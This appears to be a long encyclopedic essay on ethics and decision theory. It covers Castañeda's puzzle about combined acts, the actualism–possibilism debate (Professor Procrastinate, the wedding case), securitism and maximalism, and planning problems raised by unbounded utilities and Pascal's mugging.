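In this order, the running total approaches about 0.69. If we take two negative terms after each positive one, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which has the same terms but approaches about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Only one toss will decide the prize, so we have no reason to prefer one order of adding over another. The formula therefore can't rank the options even when an agent has only two, this game and a modest sure gain.

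Prizes with no upper limit can also make the best plan conflict with later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, each worth $1, $2, $4 or some higher power of 2. If one ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. Otherwise, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. The agent first learns what A is worth and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth about $4.57 on average, so the agent pays. It then forgets the value of A, learns the value of B, and may pay a cent for the reverse exchange. By the same reasoning, it pays again. The exchanges cancel out, so the agent loses two cents that it could have kept by refusing both. Two friends who share their winnings can lose two cents in the same way without forgetting anything, if they are in separate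 rooms and each learns the value of only one ticket.

In a finite tree this could happen only if the agent misjudged the probabilities. If B is worth more on average than A for every possible value of A, then B is worth more on average overall, so A can't also be worth more on average than B for every possible value of B. With infinitely many possible values and no limit on the prizes, both can be true.

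An agent with unlimited utilities also has to worry about small errors in its own judgement. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which a stranger claims magical powers and offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day and puts the chance that the stranger is honest at 1 in 10¹⁶. The offer therefore seems to be worth 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

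Pascal's friend Arnauld asks him to plan for the next mugger, allowing for the chance that he will misjudge the probability that the mugger is honest. Suppose muggers come in two equally common types, honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰ respectively, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough days to make the offer seem worth 1.5, so Pascal would accept every offer at the time. But the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. If he guesses the higher figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, and the offer is worth only about 0.75. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, and the offer is worth more than 7,500. The best plan is therefore to accept only the mugger who seems less honest.

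Pascal's plan and act conflict here even though he has only one choice left, because he can't count on conditioning correctly when the time comes. Pascal objects that if he knew his guesses were worthless, he should ignore them, and the conflict would disappear. In Russell's more realistic model, the guesses carry some information but have a typical error of three orders of magnitude. If Pascal then estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should plan to divide it by 225. He would refuse an offer that seemed to return a hundred times the value of his wallet but still accept one that seemed to return a thousand times as much. Wider errors require a larger correction, but the correction is always finite, so he would still hand over his wallet for a large enough offer.

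## Whether act-utilitarianism contradicts itself about combined acts, from 1968

In *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that act-utilitarianism, the classic form of act-consequentialism, gives contradictory verdicts about a pair of acts and the individual acts in it. A life is a very long combination of acts, so if the argument works for a pair, the same contradiction could arise between a whole life and the acts that make it up.

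### Castañeda's argument

One warm morning Tom, a teacher, can open the window to let in fresh air and shut the door to keep out noise from the corridor. Doing both is the best thing he can do for his students. The philosopher Fred Westphal devised the example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) uses it to explain Castañeda's argument, which needs two principles:

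- Utility: a person ought to do an act if and only if it will bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to her.
- Distribution: if a person ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Opening the window and shutting the door has better results than any alternative.
2. By the utility principle, Tom ought to do both.
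3. By distribution, he ought to open the window, and he ought to shut the door.
4. By the utility principle again, opening the window must have better results than any alternative, including shutting the door.
5. By the same reasoning, shutting the door must have better results than opening the window.
6. Lines 4 and 5 can't both be true.

Feldman (1997), in *World utilitarianism*, first published in 1975, thinks this puzzle shows that utilitarians must thoroughly rethink their theory, though he warns that a careless reader might think it minor and of interest mainly to logicians. Utilitarians had applied "right" and "wrong" to single acts, and it was natural to add that some acts have others as parts. For example, tying one's shoes consists of tying the right shoe and tying the left.

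Castañeda blamed the words "only if" in the utility principle. Without them, Tom still ought to do whatever has the best results, but he may also have duties to do things that don't beat every alternative. Opening the window could be one of these, because it is part of the best pair. But Tom can no longer use the shortened principle to work out which acts are not his duty, and Castañeda left open whether utilitarians could find another way to work this out.

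### Alternatives and times

Lars Bergström replied that opening the window and shutting the door are not alternatives. He had argued in a 1966 book that two acts are alternatives, in the sense that matters morally, only if nobody can do both. Since Tom can do both, neither has to be better than the other. Opening the window only has to be better than acts that rule it out, such as leaving the window closed.

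Castañeda (1972), in *Open Action, Utility, and Utilitarianism*, called this a very nice reply but thought it conceded his point that an act can be a duty without maximising value. He also objected, rightly, that Bergström had not given a sufficient condition for a set of acts to be the relevant alternatives. Tom could compare opening the window with leaving it closed. He could instead compare three options: opening the window and shutting the door, opening the window and leaving the door open, and leaving the window closed. Nobody can do two acts from the same list, so both lists pass Bergström's test, but they can lead to different verdicts.

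Dag Prawitz and Westphal proposed instead to attach a time to each act. Suppose Tom opens the window first and shuts the door a moment later. Opening the window then has to be better only than the other things he could do at the first moment, and shutting the door has to be better only than the other things he could do at the second. The pair has to be better than whatever else he could do over the whole period. All three acts can be best because each is compared with a different set of alternatives.

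Harold Zellner showed in the early 1970s that this doesn't always work. In the version of his counterexample that Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, present, Bill can agree to teach Ted's class next week, or he can suggest George, who is a worse teacher. If Bill agreed, he would not turn up. We can give the three possible courses these values:

| What Bill does | Value |
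|---|---|
| Agrees and teaches | 10 |
| Suggests George | 6 |
| Agrees and doesn't teach | 0 |

Agreeing and teaching is the best thing Bill can do over the whole period, so by the utility principle he ought to do it, and by distribution he ought to agree. But agreeing would lead to a value of 0, because he wouldn't teach, while suggesting George would lead to a value of 6. The utility principle therefore also implies that it is not the case that he ought to agree. So the contradiction returns even when every act has a time attached.

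Prawitz and Westphal's answer does work if Bill would teach once he had agreed, because agreeing would then lead to 10. The proof for finite decision trees also depended on the agent choosing well later.

Zellner concluded that we should give up the utility principle. He preferred to keep a rule that philosophers now call normative inheritance: if a person ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, she ought to do the other too. Distribution follows from this rule, because doing both A and B entails doing each.

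### One act, several versions

Bill's difficulty doesn't depend on the week between his promise and the class. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) gives the example of a bag of cookies. Opening it and eating just one would be best. But if you opened it, you would eat them all and be sick, so opening it would be worse than leaving it closed. Act-consequentialism then implies that you ought to open the bag and eat one cookie, but also that you ought not to open the bag. Philosophers call this the problem of act versions, because opening the bag and eating one cookie is a version of opening the bag, and the two have different consequences.

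Portmore reduces the problem to three claims that can't all be true:

- When nothing but consequences separates a person's options, an option is permissible if and only if no other would have better consequences.
- If one option is permissible and entails another, the other is permissible too.
- Sometimes an option with the best consequences entails one whose consequences are not the best.

He defends the third with the example of a doctor whose patient needs an injection. A proper dose would cure him, an improper dose would kill him, and with no injection he would suffer for a few days until another doctor treated him. The doctor despises the patient's race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she gave him an injection, it would be an improper dose. By the first claim, giving a proper dose is permissible and giving an injection is not. But by the second claim, giving an injection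 is permissible, because nobody can give a proper dose without giving an injection. Requiring only that the consequences be good enough doesn't help, since only the proper dose seems to meet that standard.

Portmore keeps the second claim because ordinary reasoning from ends to means depends on it. If you ought to bring a pumpkin pie to a family dinner and can't do so without baking one, you conclude that you may bake one.

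Others are willing to give this up. Nair's *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism* (2022) compares three theories that judge every act by what would happen if the agent did it, and shows that all three must reject inheritance. The table applies the theories to Bill, assuming that he can already choose to agree and teach. For simplicity, it also assumes that his only way of not agreeing is to suggest George.

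| Bill ought to do an act if and only if … | Agree? | Suggest George? | Agree and teach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has a better outcome than not doing it | No | Yes | Yes |
| it has a better outcome than every act that rules it out | No | No | Yes |
| not doing it is impermissible, because some act that rules this out has a better outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row gives a view often credited to Jeremy Bentham, and the middle row gives G. E. Moore's. The last row comes from a common modern definition of which acts are permissible, and its result is the worst because it implies that Bill both ought to agree and ought not to.

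Moore's theory never requires two things that a person can't do together. If Bill ought to do each of two acts, he ought to do both. So act-utilitarianism can avoid contradicting itself if its defenders stop assuming that someone who ought to do two acts together ought to do each of them. Nair finds that assumption plausible and considers giving it up a drawback. On Moore's theory, Bill ought to agree and teach, but it isn't the case that he ought to agree. If we add the usual assumption that an act is permissible unless one ought not to do it, Bill is permitted to suggest George, even though that would prevent him from agreeing and teaching, the only thing in the table that he ought to do.

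Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, defends the view credited to Bentham. The view seems to make impossible demands, because Bill ought to suggest George and also ought to agree and teach. Gustafsson answers that a person can avoid violating a duty by fulfilling it or by making it lapse. If Bill did agree and teach, agreeing would have led to teaching, so it would have had a better outcome than suggesting George, and he would have had no duty to suggest George. More generally, a person who carries out the best combination of acts open to her does nothing wrong. If one of those acts were wrong, leaving it out would have led to something better, and nothing better was available.

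The drawback is that an act's moral status depends on what the agent actually does. Erik Carlson objected that such a theory can't guide anyone, because people can't deliberate about what to do if they already know what they will do. Gustafsson replies that Bill can choose the best combination of acts without knowing what he will do, because he needs to know only how good each combination would be.

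Jacob Ross raised a different worry about the same theory. Ace's granddaughter asks for a glass of water, and he is about to give her arsenic by mistake, which will kill her. Drain cleaner would injure her badly but not kill her. Since Ace would give her arsenic if he didn't give her drain cleaner, the theory implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner. For the same reason, he ought to give her bleach, and he ought to give her ammonia. Gustafsson points out that Ace would still be doing wrong if he gave her any of these, because he would be failing to give her water. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it is still strange for a moral theory to include a duty to give a child bleach, even if the duty would lapse as soon as Ace gave her water.

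### Judging the whole life first

Feldman and several later philosophers keep the rule that duties pass from a whole to its parts, and change what they evaluate first. Feldman starts from possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might go. At any time, a person can still bring about some of these worlds by acting in one way or another. In a book of 1986, he held that she ought to see to it that something happens if and only if:

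- it happens in some world that she can still bring about, and
- no world that she can still bring about, and that is at least as good as that one, lacks it.

If there is a single best world, an agent ought to do whatever she does in it. The best world is the one in which Bill agrees and teaches, and he can still bring it about, so he ought to agree and he ought to teach. Castañeda's contradiction doesn't arise, because agreeing doesn't have to have better results than teaching. What Bill would actually do after agreeing doesn't affect what he ought to do.

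Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, uses a similar structure to explain prudent action, by which he means making the most of one's life by one's own standards. He pictures a life as a decision tree and calls the acts along any path through it a life-strategy. A person is ideally prudent if she follows the best life-strategy available to her, and a single act is prudent only derivatively. For simplicity, Bricker assumes that everything except her free acts is determined, so each life-strategy leads to exactly one life. He says that extending the account to risk is more or less routine, with expected utility replacing utility.

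Bricker's main difficulty is that people's values change. He imagines a man who achieves everything he wanted in his youth but decides in old age that it was worthless. The man's life was prudent by the standards he held when young, but grossly imprudent by those he holds now. Strotz had found no obvious standard for judging such a life as a whole, but Bricker wants a single, timeless ranking that gives weight to the preferences of every period.

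Some conflicts disappear when preferences are about whole lives. Before a large meal you may want dessert, although you won't want it when it comes. If you want it only if you will still be hungry for it, you already prefer a life in which you don't get it. Other desires have no such condition. A person's choices also help determine what she will value, so different lives would give her different timeless preferences, and she can't simply choose the life that ranks highest by them. She has to compare how well each life would satisfy the preferences she would have in it. Bricker regards this comparison as one of the chief problems for any theory of prudence. If it can't be made, there may be no best life-strategy, even among finitely many.

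In his theory, the prudent act is whichever would in fact turn out best for the agent, whether or not she could know it. He doesn't claim that it is rational to be prudent, or that anyone could use the theory when deciding what to do.

These theories are forms of maximalism, which Cohen and Timmerman explain in terms of maximal act-sets. Roughly, a maximal act-set is everything a person would do, from now until the last act she can perform, if she followed one of the courses open to her. Maximalism holds that her basic duty is to carry out the best of these sets, and that she has a duty to perform each act in it because it is part of that set.

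Portmore defines a maximal option as one that no other option entails, apart from options equivalent to it in every morally relevant respect. The definition doesn't mention a lifetime. A maximalist tests only maximal options for whatever feature makes acts right, such as having the best consequences. On this view, any less specific option is permissible if and only if some permissible option entails it. An omnist tests every option for the right-making feature. Portmore thinks almost all moral theories, including the standard versions of utilitarianism and Kantianism, are omnist and need revision.

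He illustrates the difference with a doctor, Singh, who can give a patient two drugs at the same moment, one with each hand. Both together will cure him of a painful condition, either one alone will kill him, and without them the condition will become incurable. Singh has a grudge against him and is going to give him just one. If she gave him drug A, she wouldn't give him drug B, and vice versa, so either injection would kill him. The maximalist can still say that she may give him A and may give him B, because she may give him both. If giving A is permissible, that can't be because it would turn out well.

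The relevant maximal option may be much shorter than a life. According to possibilism, it runs to a person's last act, as long as she could take each step when the time came. Portmore counts only what a person can ensure by responding properly to her reasons now. If Bill will skip the class whatever he resolves today, then agreeing and teaching isn't among his present options. So a maximalist needs a best maximal option, but that option is a best life only if a person can now settle how the rest of her life will go.

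### Objections to starting from the whole

In 2014 Gustafsson argued that maximalism can miss a difference that matters, because a person can do the same acts with different intentions. Portmore retells the objection with two boxes. You can agree to take part or decline. If you agree, you later take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or both that box and an opaque one, and you must accept whatever is inside, even a debt of a million dollars. After you agree, you learn that the opaque box holds $1 if, when you agreed, you intended to take both boxes, and $1,000,001 if you did not.

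Someone who agrees with an open mind, and decides to take both boxes after hearing this, leaves with $1,001,001, while someone who recklessly intended to take both from the start leaves with $1,001. Both people agreed and took both boxes, so if a maximal option consists only of voluntary acts, the maximalist must count their two courses as one option when there should be two. The maximalist then can't require the first person's course instead of the second's.

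Portmore replies that an option can include forming an intention. People can't form intentions at will, as the toxin puzzle shows, but they can have duties about things they don't do at will, such as not forgetting an anniversary or wanting what is best for their children. Once intentions count as part of an option, the two courses are different options and the maximalist can require the better one. This answers the objection, but the theory is then no longer about acts alone, because it also covers a person's attitudes. Gustafsson's own solution in 2014 was to evaluate complete combinations of the acts a person might do. By 2024 he had acknowledged that this, too, departs from act-consequentialism.

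Gustafsson later objects that maximalists explain wrongness in two different ways. If a person ought to do an act, not doing it is wrong. But not doing something is rarely a maximal option, because there are usually many ways of not doing it. A maximalist therefore says that a maximal option is wrong because it has worse consequences than another, and that a less specific act is wrong because no permissible option entails it. Gustafsson finds it odd that two acts should be wrong in the same sense for such different reasons.

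Portmore thinks the indirect explanation is the natural one, even though brushing your teeth tonight seems permissible simply because it prevents decay. Suppose that if you brush, a demon will kill your family unless you then drink a glass of orange juice, and that brushing and then drinking the juice would damage your teeth more than not brushing. Then brushing is impermissible, because there is no acceptable way to continue. This argument is convincing about brushing and about Singh's injections if you already accept that a part of a permissible whole must be permissible. Gustafsson rejects that principle, so he doesn't need to explain why Singh may give drug A.

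A different objection is that nobody can choose a whole life, because practical reasoning ends in an act, and at any moment a person can perform only the next one. She may believe that a certain sequence of acts would be best, but it doesn't follow that she should do the first, since doing it might turn out badly if she wouldn't continue. On this view, whether to agree and which sequence is best are different questions for Bill, and only the first is practical.

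This objection is right that starting a plan is different from carrying it out, as Strotz's spendthrift shows. But it is less damaging to maximalism than it looks. If a person could carry out a sequence all at once, the objection's defenders would count it as a single act with many parts. The important question is therefore how much a person can settle in one decision, which Portmore also asks when he decides how long a maximal option is. The objection also does not address the simultaneous cases. Singh can give both drugs in a single act, so someone who evaluates only acts still has to say whether she may give drug A.

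### If there is no best life

Whether act-consequentialism needs a best life to exist depends partly on which of these theories one accepts. Portmore considers a case much like God's offer of any finite lifespan. You can think of any number, and you and your loved ones will get that many days in heaven. No maximal option is best, and Portmore accepts that you therefore have no permissible option. On his theory, even thinking of some number or other is impermissible, because no permissible option entails it.

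An omnist can judge thinking of some number by its own consequences and call it permissible, because it has a better outcome than thinking of none. Thinking of any particular number is still wrong. Under Feldman's definition, you ought to think of a number greater than 10, because some world in which you do so is better than every world in which you don't. The same is true of 100, 1,000 and every other number, so you can satisfy any finite number of these duties but not all of them.

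Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, argues that, on some standard assumptions about free will and about what would have happened otherwise, nobody can comply with objective act-consequentialism even in some choices between finitely many acts. If the value of each act stayed the same whichever one the agent did, at least one act would be at least as good as every other. So in such a choice, what an alternative would have led to must depend on which act the agent actually does. The three boxes in a circle are an example if the predictor is never wrong, because the $100 is then always in the box after the one the agent ends up with.

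## What to do if one will later fail, from 1976

Bill could agree to teach a colleague's class and then teach it, but if he agreed, he would not turn up. In many longer plans, too, the best course begins with a step that the agent would follow with a bad one. In 1976 Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, and Jordan Howard Sobel independently argued that what a person ought to do now depends on what she would actually do later. Philosophers still disagree about this.

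### Professor Procrastinate

A professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and he has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the book would get a late review or none, which is the worst outcome. Declining is second best. Only his own habits would stop him from writing the review. Goldman devised the original case in 1978. This version comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986), which also named the two sides of the dispute.

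According to possibilism, the professor ought to accept. On this view, a person ought to do an act if and only if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform from then until her last act. It doesn't matter whether she would do the rest of the series, as long as she could. Feldman's theory, on which Bill ought to agree to teach, is a form of possibilism.

According to actualism, the professor should decline. On this view, a person ought to do an act if and only if what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else at that time.

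If we apply the actualist rule to series of acts as well as single acts, it gives the professor two duties he can't both fulfil. He ought to decline, because accepting would turn out worse, and he ought to accept and write, because that series would turn out best. Goldman avoided this in 1976 by applying the rule to one act at a time, in order. A person ought to do the best act available now, given what would follow, and then the best act available after that. The professor never acquires a duty to write the review, because he ought not to accept it in the first place. Sobel got the same result by considering only the lives that a person could secure by what she does now.

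Jackson and Pargetter accepted both demands. On their view, the professor ought to say no if the question is whether to say yes or no, but he ought to say yes and write if the question is what to do over the coming months. They held that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought, and in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that theirs does not. If the professor did say yes and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after saying yes, so he would have no duty to say no. But they have to deny that if someone ought to say yes and write, he ought to say yes.

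### The wedding in numbers

Cohen and Timmerman use a case in which Alice has promised to attend her former partner's wedding. If she goes and stays sober, everyone has a good time, which is worth 20. If she goes and gets drunk, she ruins the day, which is worth −20. If she declines and works on a paper at home, that is worth 15. She can stay sober, but if she accepted, she would get drunk.

Suppose Alice doesn't know this for certain, and gives herself a probability p of staying sober. Accepting then has an expected utility of

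20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20

This is more than 15 only if p is above 35/40, or 7/8.

| Alice's probability of staying sober | Expected utility of accepting | Expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.875 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |

The best contingent plan is to accept and stay sober, whatever p is. Folding back also recommends accepting, because it assumes that Alice will choose well at the wedding. But an agent who maximises step by step uses her real beliefs about her later choices, so she declines if she expects to lapse. The actualist agrees, and decision theorists call this choice sophisticated. Van Someren Greve (2012), in *Objective Consequentialism and Avoidable Imperfections*, points out the similarity between actualism and sophisticated choice.

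Actualism differs from expected utility theory because actualists usually state their theory in its objective form, where what Alice should do depends on what she would in fact do later, whatever she believes. If she would in fact stay sober but gives this a probability of only 0.8, she should accept according to objective actualism but decline if she maximises expected utility.

In general, if the best result is worth b, the middle one m and the worst w, starting on the best course maximises expected utility only if the probability of finishing it is above (m − w)/(b − w). This threshold rises as the worst result gets worse. If Alice might drive home drunk and kill someone, and w is −2,000, she has to be more than 99.75% sure that she will finish the best course.

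She may also be able to change p. According to *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), a blog post that defends actualism, a person's present options include making resolutions and taking precautions against her own later faults. If a friend could reliably keep Alice away from the bar, but this lowered the value of the outcome by 2 units, accepting the friend's help would be worth 18 units, so she should accept. The post applies the same reasoning to a professor whose resolution to write a review has a 50% chance of holding. He should accept if an even chance of a review is worth more than declining.

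### Why one might still accept

Possibilists can appeal to the idea that we ought to do the best we can, which many people find attractive in consequentialism. Alice can attend and stay sober, and nothing else she can do is as good. Possibilism also keeps the rule that if someone ought to do the whole of something, they ought to do each part of it.

Van Someren Greve turns the idea into an argument about reasons. If Alice ought to decline, she must have most reason to decline. For a consequentialist, the strength of her reasons depends only on the value of the results she can bring about. She can bring about a result worth 20, and declining brings about one worth 15. So she doesn't have most reason to decline, and it can't be true that she ought to.

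An actualist can reply that Alice can't now bring about the result worth 20 if no resolution she makes today would keep her sober at the wedding. *Actualism and Complex Actions* argues that possibilists confuse what a person controls at some time or other with what she controls at the moment of choice. It compares Alice with one of two prisoners who would both do well if neither betrayed the other. They could achieve this together, but neither can choose it alone, and a prisoner who knows that the other will betray him has to take that into account.

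The comparison treats Alice's later self as another person. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests that we are less closely connected to our remote future selves than to our near ones. Carlson (1995), in *Actualism and Possibilism*, considers whether we should therefore treat our acts in old age much like other people's acts, and tomorrow's acts much like today's. Carlson thinks principles that reflected this gradual weakening of connection would become hopelessly complicated.

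Many people object that actualism makes bad character an excuse. Under actualism, Alice escapes a duty to keep her promise because she is disposed to misbehave. Actualism can also require terrible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Under actualism, he ought to kill one. Jackson and Pargetter can at least add that he ought to kill nobody over the two days, so he will have violated a duty. Goldman's and Sobel's 1976 versions of actualism don't allow for this duty.

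Possibilism has the opposite problem, because it tells Alice to accept even if she would drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists reply that people can have conditional duties. On their view, Alice ought to accept and stay sober, but given that she won't stay sober if she accepts, she ought to decline. They deny that she can conclude from this that she ought to decline outright, because she is able to stay sober if she accepts.

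This reply may not help someone who has to decide today. A friend who knew Alice well would surely tell her to stay at home. Feldman grants this but denies that good advice has to be true. If a child always did the opposite of what we said, and many lives depended on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This explains how a friend might have to mislead Alice about her duty, but it works less well when Alice advises herself, since she would have to act against what she believed she ought to do.

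Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a choice that affects only the chooser. Smith would enjoy a trip but is afraid of flying, and if he bought a ticket he would not board the plane, so buying one seems foolish. Woodard argues that if facts about a person's later conduct matter to prudence, they should matter to morality too. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that Smith has the same control over boarding whether the question is one of prudence or morality, so he ought to buy the ticket either way. This is consistent, but it means that prudence requires Smith to spend money on a ticket he will not use.

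Possibilism can also excuse bad character. Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that we should give more to charity. Playing games and giving tomorrow would be as good as reading and giving tomorrow, but he would give only if he read Singer. Possibilism permits the video games because he could still give afterwards, while actualism requires him to read.

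### What a present intention can secure

Goldman changed her mind in 1978 after considering acts a person does at the same time. A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow lorry. It would be best to stay in lane and not accelerate. Changing lanes would disrupt the traffic, and doing it without accelerating would disrupt it more. Accelerating without changing lanes would mean hitting the lorry, the worst result. In fact, the driver is about to change lanes without accelerating.

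Suppose a driver is going to change lanes but isn't going to accelerate. It seems that she ought to accelerate, since she will change lanes, and that she ought to stay in lane, since she won't accelerate. But if she accelerated and stayed in lane, she would crash. Goldman concluded that we shouldn't treat either act as given when the driver controls both, and should compare complete combinations of what she can do at that moment. Jackson and Pargetter tell the driver to stay in lane without accelerating if she asks what to do, but say yes if she asks only whether to accelerate. Carlson objects that someone who knew everything a theory prescribed for her should know what to do, and this driver would be confused.

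Securitism extends Goldman's idea to later acts. A course of action is securable if a person would carry it out provided she formed the right intention now. Like possibilists, securitists compare whole courses of action, but only the securable ones. Portmore gives the underlying principle in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*. When we ask whether a person ought to do one thing, we shouldn't hold fixed that she will do another if she now has just as much control over the second as over the first.

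Alice's duty then depends on why she would drink.

| Case | Possibilism | Actualism (1976) | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would drink whatever she resolved today | Accept | Decline | Decline |
| She would stay sober if she resolved to today, but if she accepted she would do so without resolving to | Accept | Decline | Accept |
| She would stay sober | Accept | Accept | Accept |

In the second case, Alice can excuse herself under actualism by saying that she is going to misbehave. Securitism rules out this excuse because a sincere decision would prevent the misbehaviour.

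Portmore adds that the necessary beliefs and desires must be ones that the agent may reasonably have. Suppose someone could make sure at two o'clock that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. He isn't required to believe that, so at two o'clock he has no duty to eat the healthy dinner, though he may have one at six.

The first row still excuses Alice because of her character. Vessel (2015) objects in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* that securitism makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones. Securitism requires a reliable professor to accept the invitation and write the review, but allows Professor Procrastinate to decline and do something else. Securitists can answer that people who can't secure a result today differ from those who can, whatever the cause. This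 answer is more convincing when the cause is forgetfulness or fear than when it is indifference to other people.

### Duties that lapse before they fall due

Cohen and Timmerman press an objection Jacob Ross raised in 2012. Suppose that if Alice stayed at home, she would play video games (worth 5) although she could work on her paper (worth 15), and that no resolution she makes today would change this. Today she can secure only attending the wedding drunk (worth −20) or playing video games at home. Securitism therefore requires her to decline the invitation and play video games.

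When the evening comes, she can secure an evening's work by deciding to work, so securitism will then require her to do that. The duty she has today to play video games will lapse before she can fulfil it, even if she does nothing wrong in the meantime. This is the nonratifiability problem, which Cohen and Timmerman think also affects actualism.

Ross proposed a rule meant to avoid this problem. At every moment from now on, a person must do whatever is common to all the best courses she can secure at that moment, leaving aside anything that depends on intentions she will form later. Cohen and Timmerman argue that the rule, applied today, still requires Alice to play video games. But whether she plays them depends on what she intends once she is at home. So the rule, applied today, seems not to settle whether she should play, and applied in the evening, it requires her to work. The Stanford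 Encyclopedia gives this reading of Ross's rule in a parallel case.

They also argue that the problem matters. Suppose Alice is fully rational and knows that she will have decisive reason to work that evening. She can't sincerely decide today to play video games instead, much as nobody in the toxin puzzle can intend to drink the toxin. If she can't decide this, she can't have a duty to do so. A securitist might say that she ought to decide to stay at home and work. But that decision would lead her to play video games, so the course she ought to decide on would differ from the course that makes her decision right. If the securitist says only that she ought to decline, the value of declining still depends on her playing video games.

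An agent who maximises expected utility at each step doesn't have this problem. Alice declines because she predicts a result worth 5, which is better than −20. She predicts that she will play video games, but she doesn't have to approve of doing so. That evening she faces a new choice, and working is better. A contradiction can arise only if a theory turns the prediction into a duty, as securitism does by holding that a duty to follow a whole course implies a duty to do each part of it.

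### Two kinds of "ought"

Cohen and Timmerman favour hybridism, which gives possibilism and actualism different roles. In their version, a person is morally obliged to carry out the best series of acts she can perform, so Alice is morally obliged to accept and stay sober. There is also a practical "ought", which takes account of her faults. If she can't secure the best series now, she practically ought to take the least bad course she can secure. Alice therefore practically ought to decline, even though declining is morally wrong.

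This explains why a friend would tell her to decline and her former partner could still blame her for not coming. Moral obligations follow the best series, so they don't lapse as long as she fulfils them. The practical "ought" guides action, so it doesn't require her to risk killing pedestrians.

Yet in the practical sense of "ought", the murderer still ought to kill one person today to avoid killing ten tomorrow. Hybridists can insist that the killing is wrong, but they still have to advise it. Possibilists may also wonder what they would gain from hybridism, since they already say that Alice ought to decline given that she won't stay sober. The main difference is that hybridists give her unconditional advice.

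Michael McKinsey proposed a theory with more than two levels of duty in 1979. Suppose Ben can press no button, which kills nobody, or one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he violates a first duty to press nothing, a second duty to press the first button, and a third duty to press the second. If he presses nothing, he never has the other two duties. McKinsey's theory accounts for how far Ben fell short, but it ranks entire lives, so it still requires a ranking of everything he could do from now on.

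### The rest of one's life

Jackson and Pargetter suggest that the question of how to spend a whole life has an answer. In a passage that Carlson quotes, they hold that a person ought to follow the best course of action that would fill her remaining years. On their theory, this answer may not settle what she ought to do today. The best life open to Professor Procrastinate might begin with accepting the invitation, and he would still be right to decline it.

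Carlson doubts that it makes sense in general to prescribe whole lives, because people can seldom perform extremely long sequences of acts. Whether he is right depends on what being able to perform a sequence requires. In 1976, Goldman held that a person can perform a sequence if they can do the first act now, would then be able to do the second, and so on. In this sense, almost anyone can perform a very long sequence. In 1978, she decided instead that a person can do something at a later time only if they would do it then if they wanted to now. Few people can perform a whole life in that sense, since what they want now rarely determines what they will do in forty years.

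Carlson's objection looks strongest if a person must be able to intend the whole sequence. A student starting a doctorate can't now intend to write about an idea she hasn't yet studied. But Portmore points out that she may still be able to secure the doctorate. Resolving now to begin is enough if it would lead her to finish, even though she can't foresee most of the steps. Some long courses are therefore securable, but only for people whose resolutions have reliable effects over many years. For everyone else, the best course they can secure will usually include later mistakes, and securitists hold that this is the course that matters.

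Jennie Louise applies the dispute to people who wonder whether morality demands a life of sacrifice. A possibilist judges a commitment to such a life by the best result it could have, and an actualist by the result it would actually have. On the actualist view, someone who would give away her savings and then abandon the effort in bitterness might have a duty to promise less, while someone who would persevere might have to promise everything.

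### Predicting one's own choices

The calculation for Alice includes a probability that she will do something she is free to do or not do. Some philosophers think nobody can have such a probability while still making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn took this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Liu and Price report that some writers regard it as almost a platitude and others as clearly false.

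Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) examines two arguments that it does. One ties degrees of belief to betting. Suppose you slightly prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if you order coffee. If you take the bet and order coffee, that shows you care more about gaining $10 than about having tea. It doesn't show that you thought you were 90% likely to order coffee, because you controlled the outcome.

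According to the other argument, such probabilities are useless. To choose between tea and coffee, you ask how good each would be if you ordered it, and neither calculation uses the probability that you will order it. This is true of the simple formula for expected utility, but not of some problems about predictors. In the example of the three boxes in a circle, the causal agent's probability that it would keep box A affected its probability that each box held the money. Levi treated this as an objection to causal decision theory.

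They also disagree about how much the thesis claims. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Under the weak version, a person choosing among options gives none of them a probability of zero or one, while under the strong version she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that even the weak version, as Rabinowicz words it, is false.

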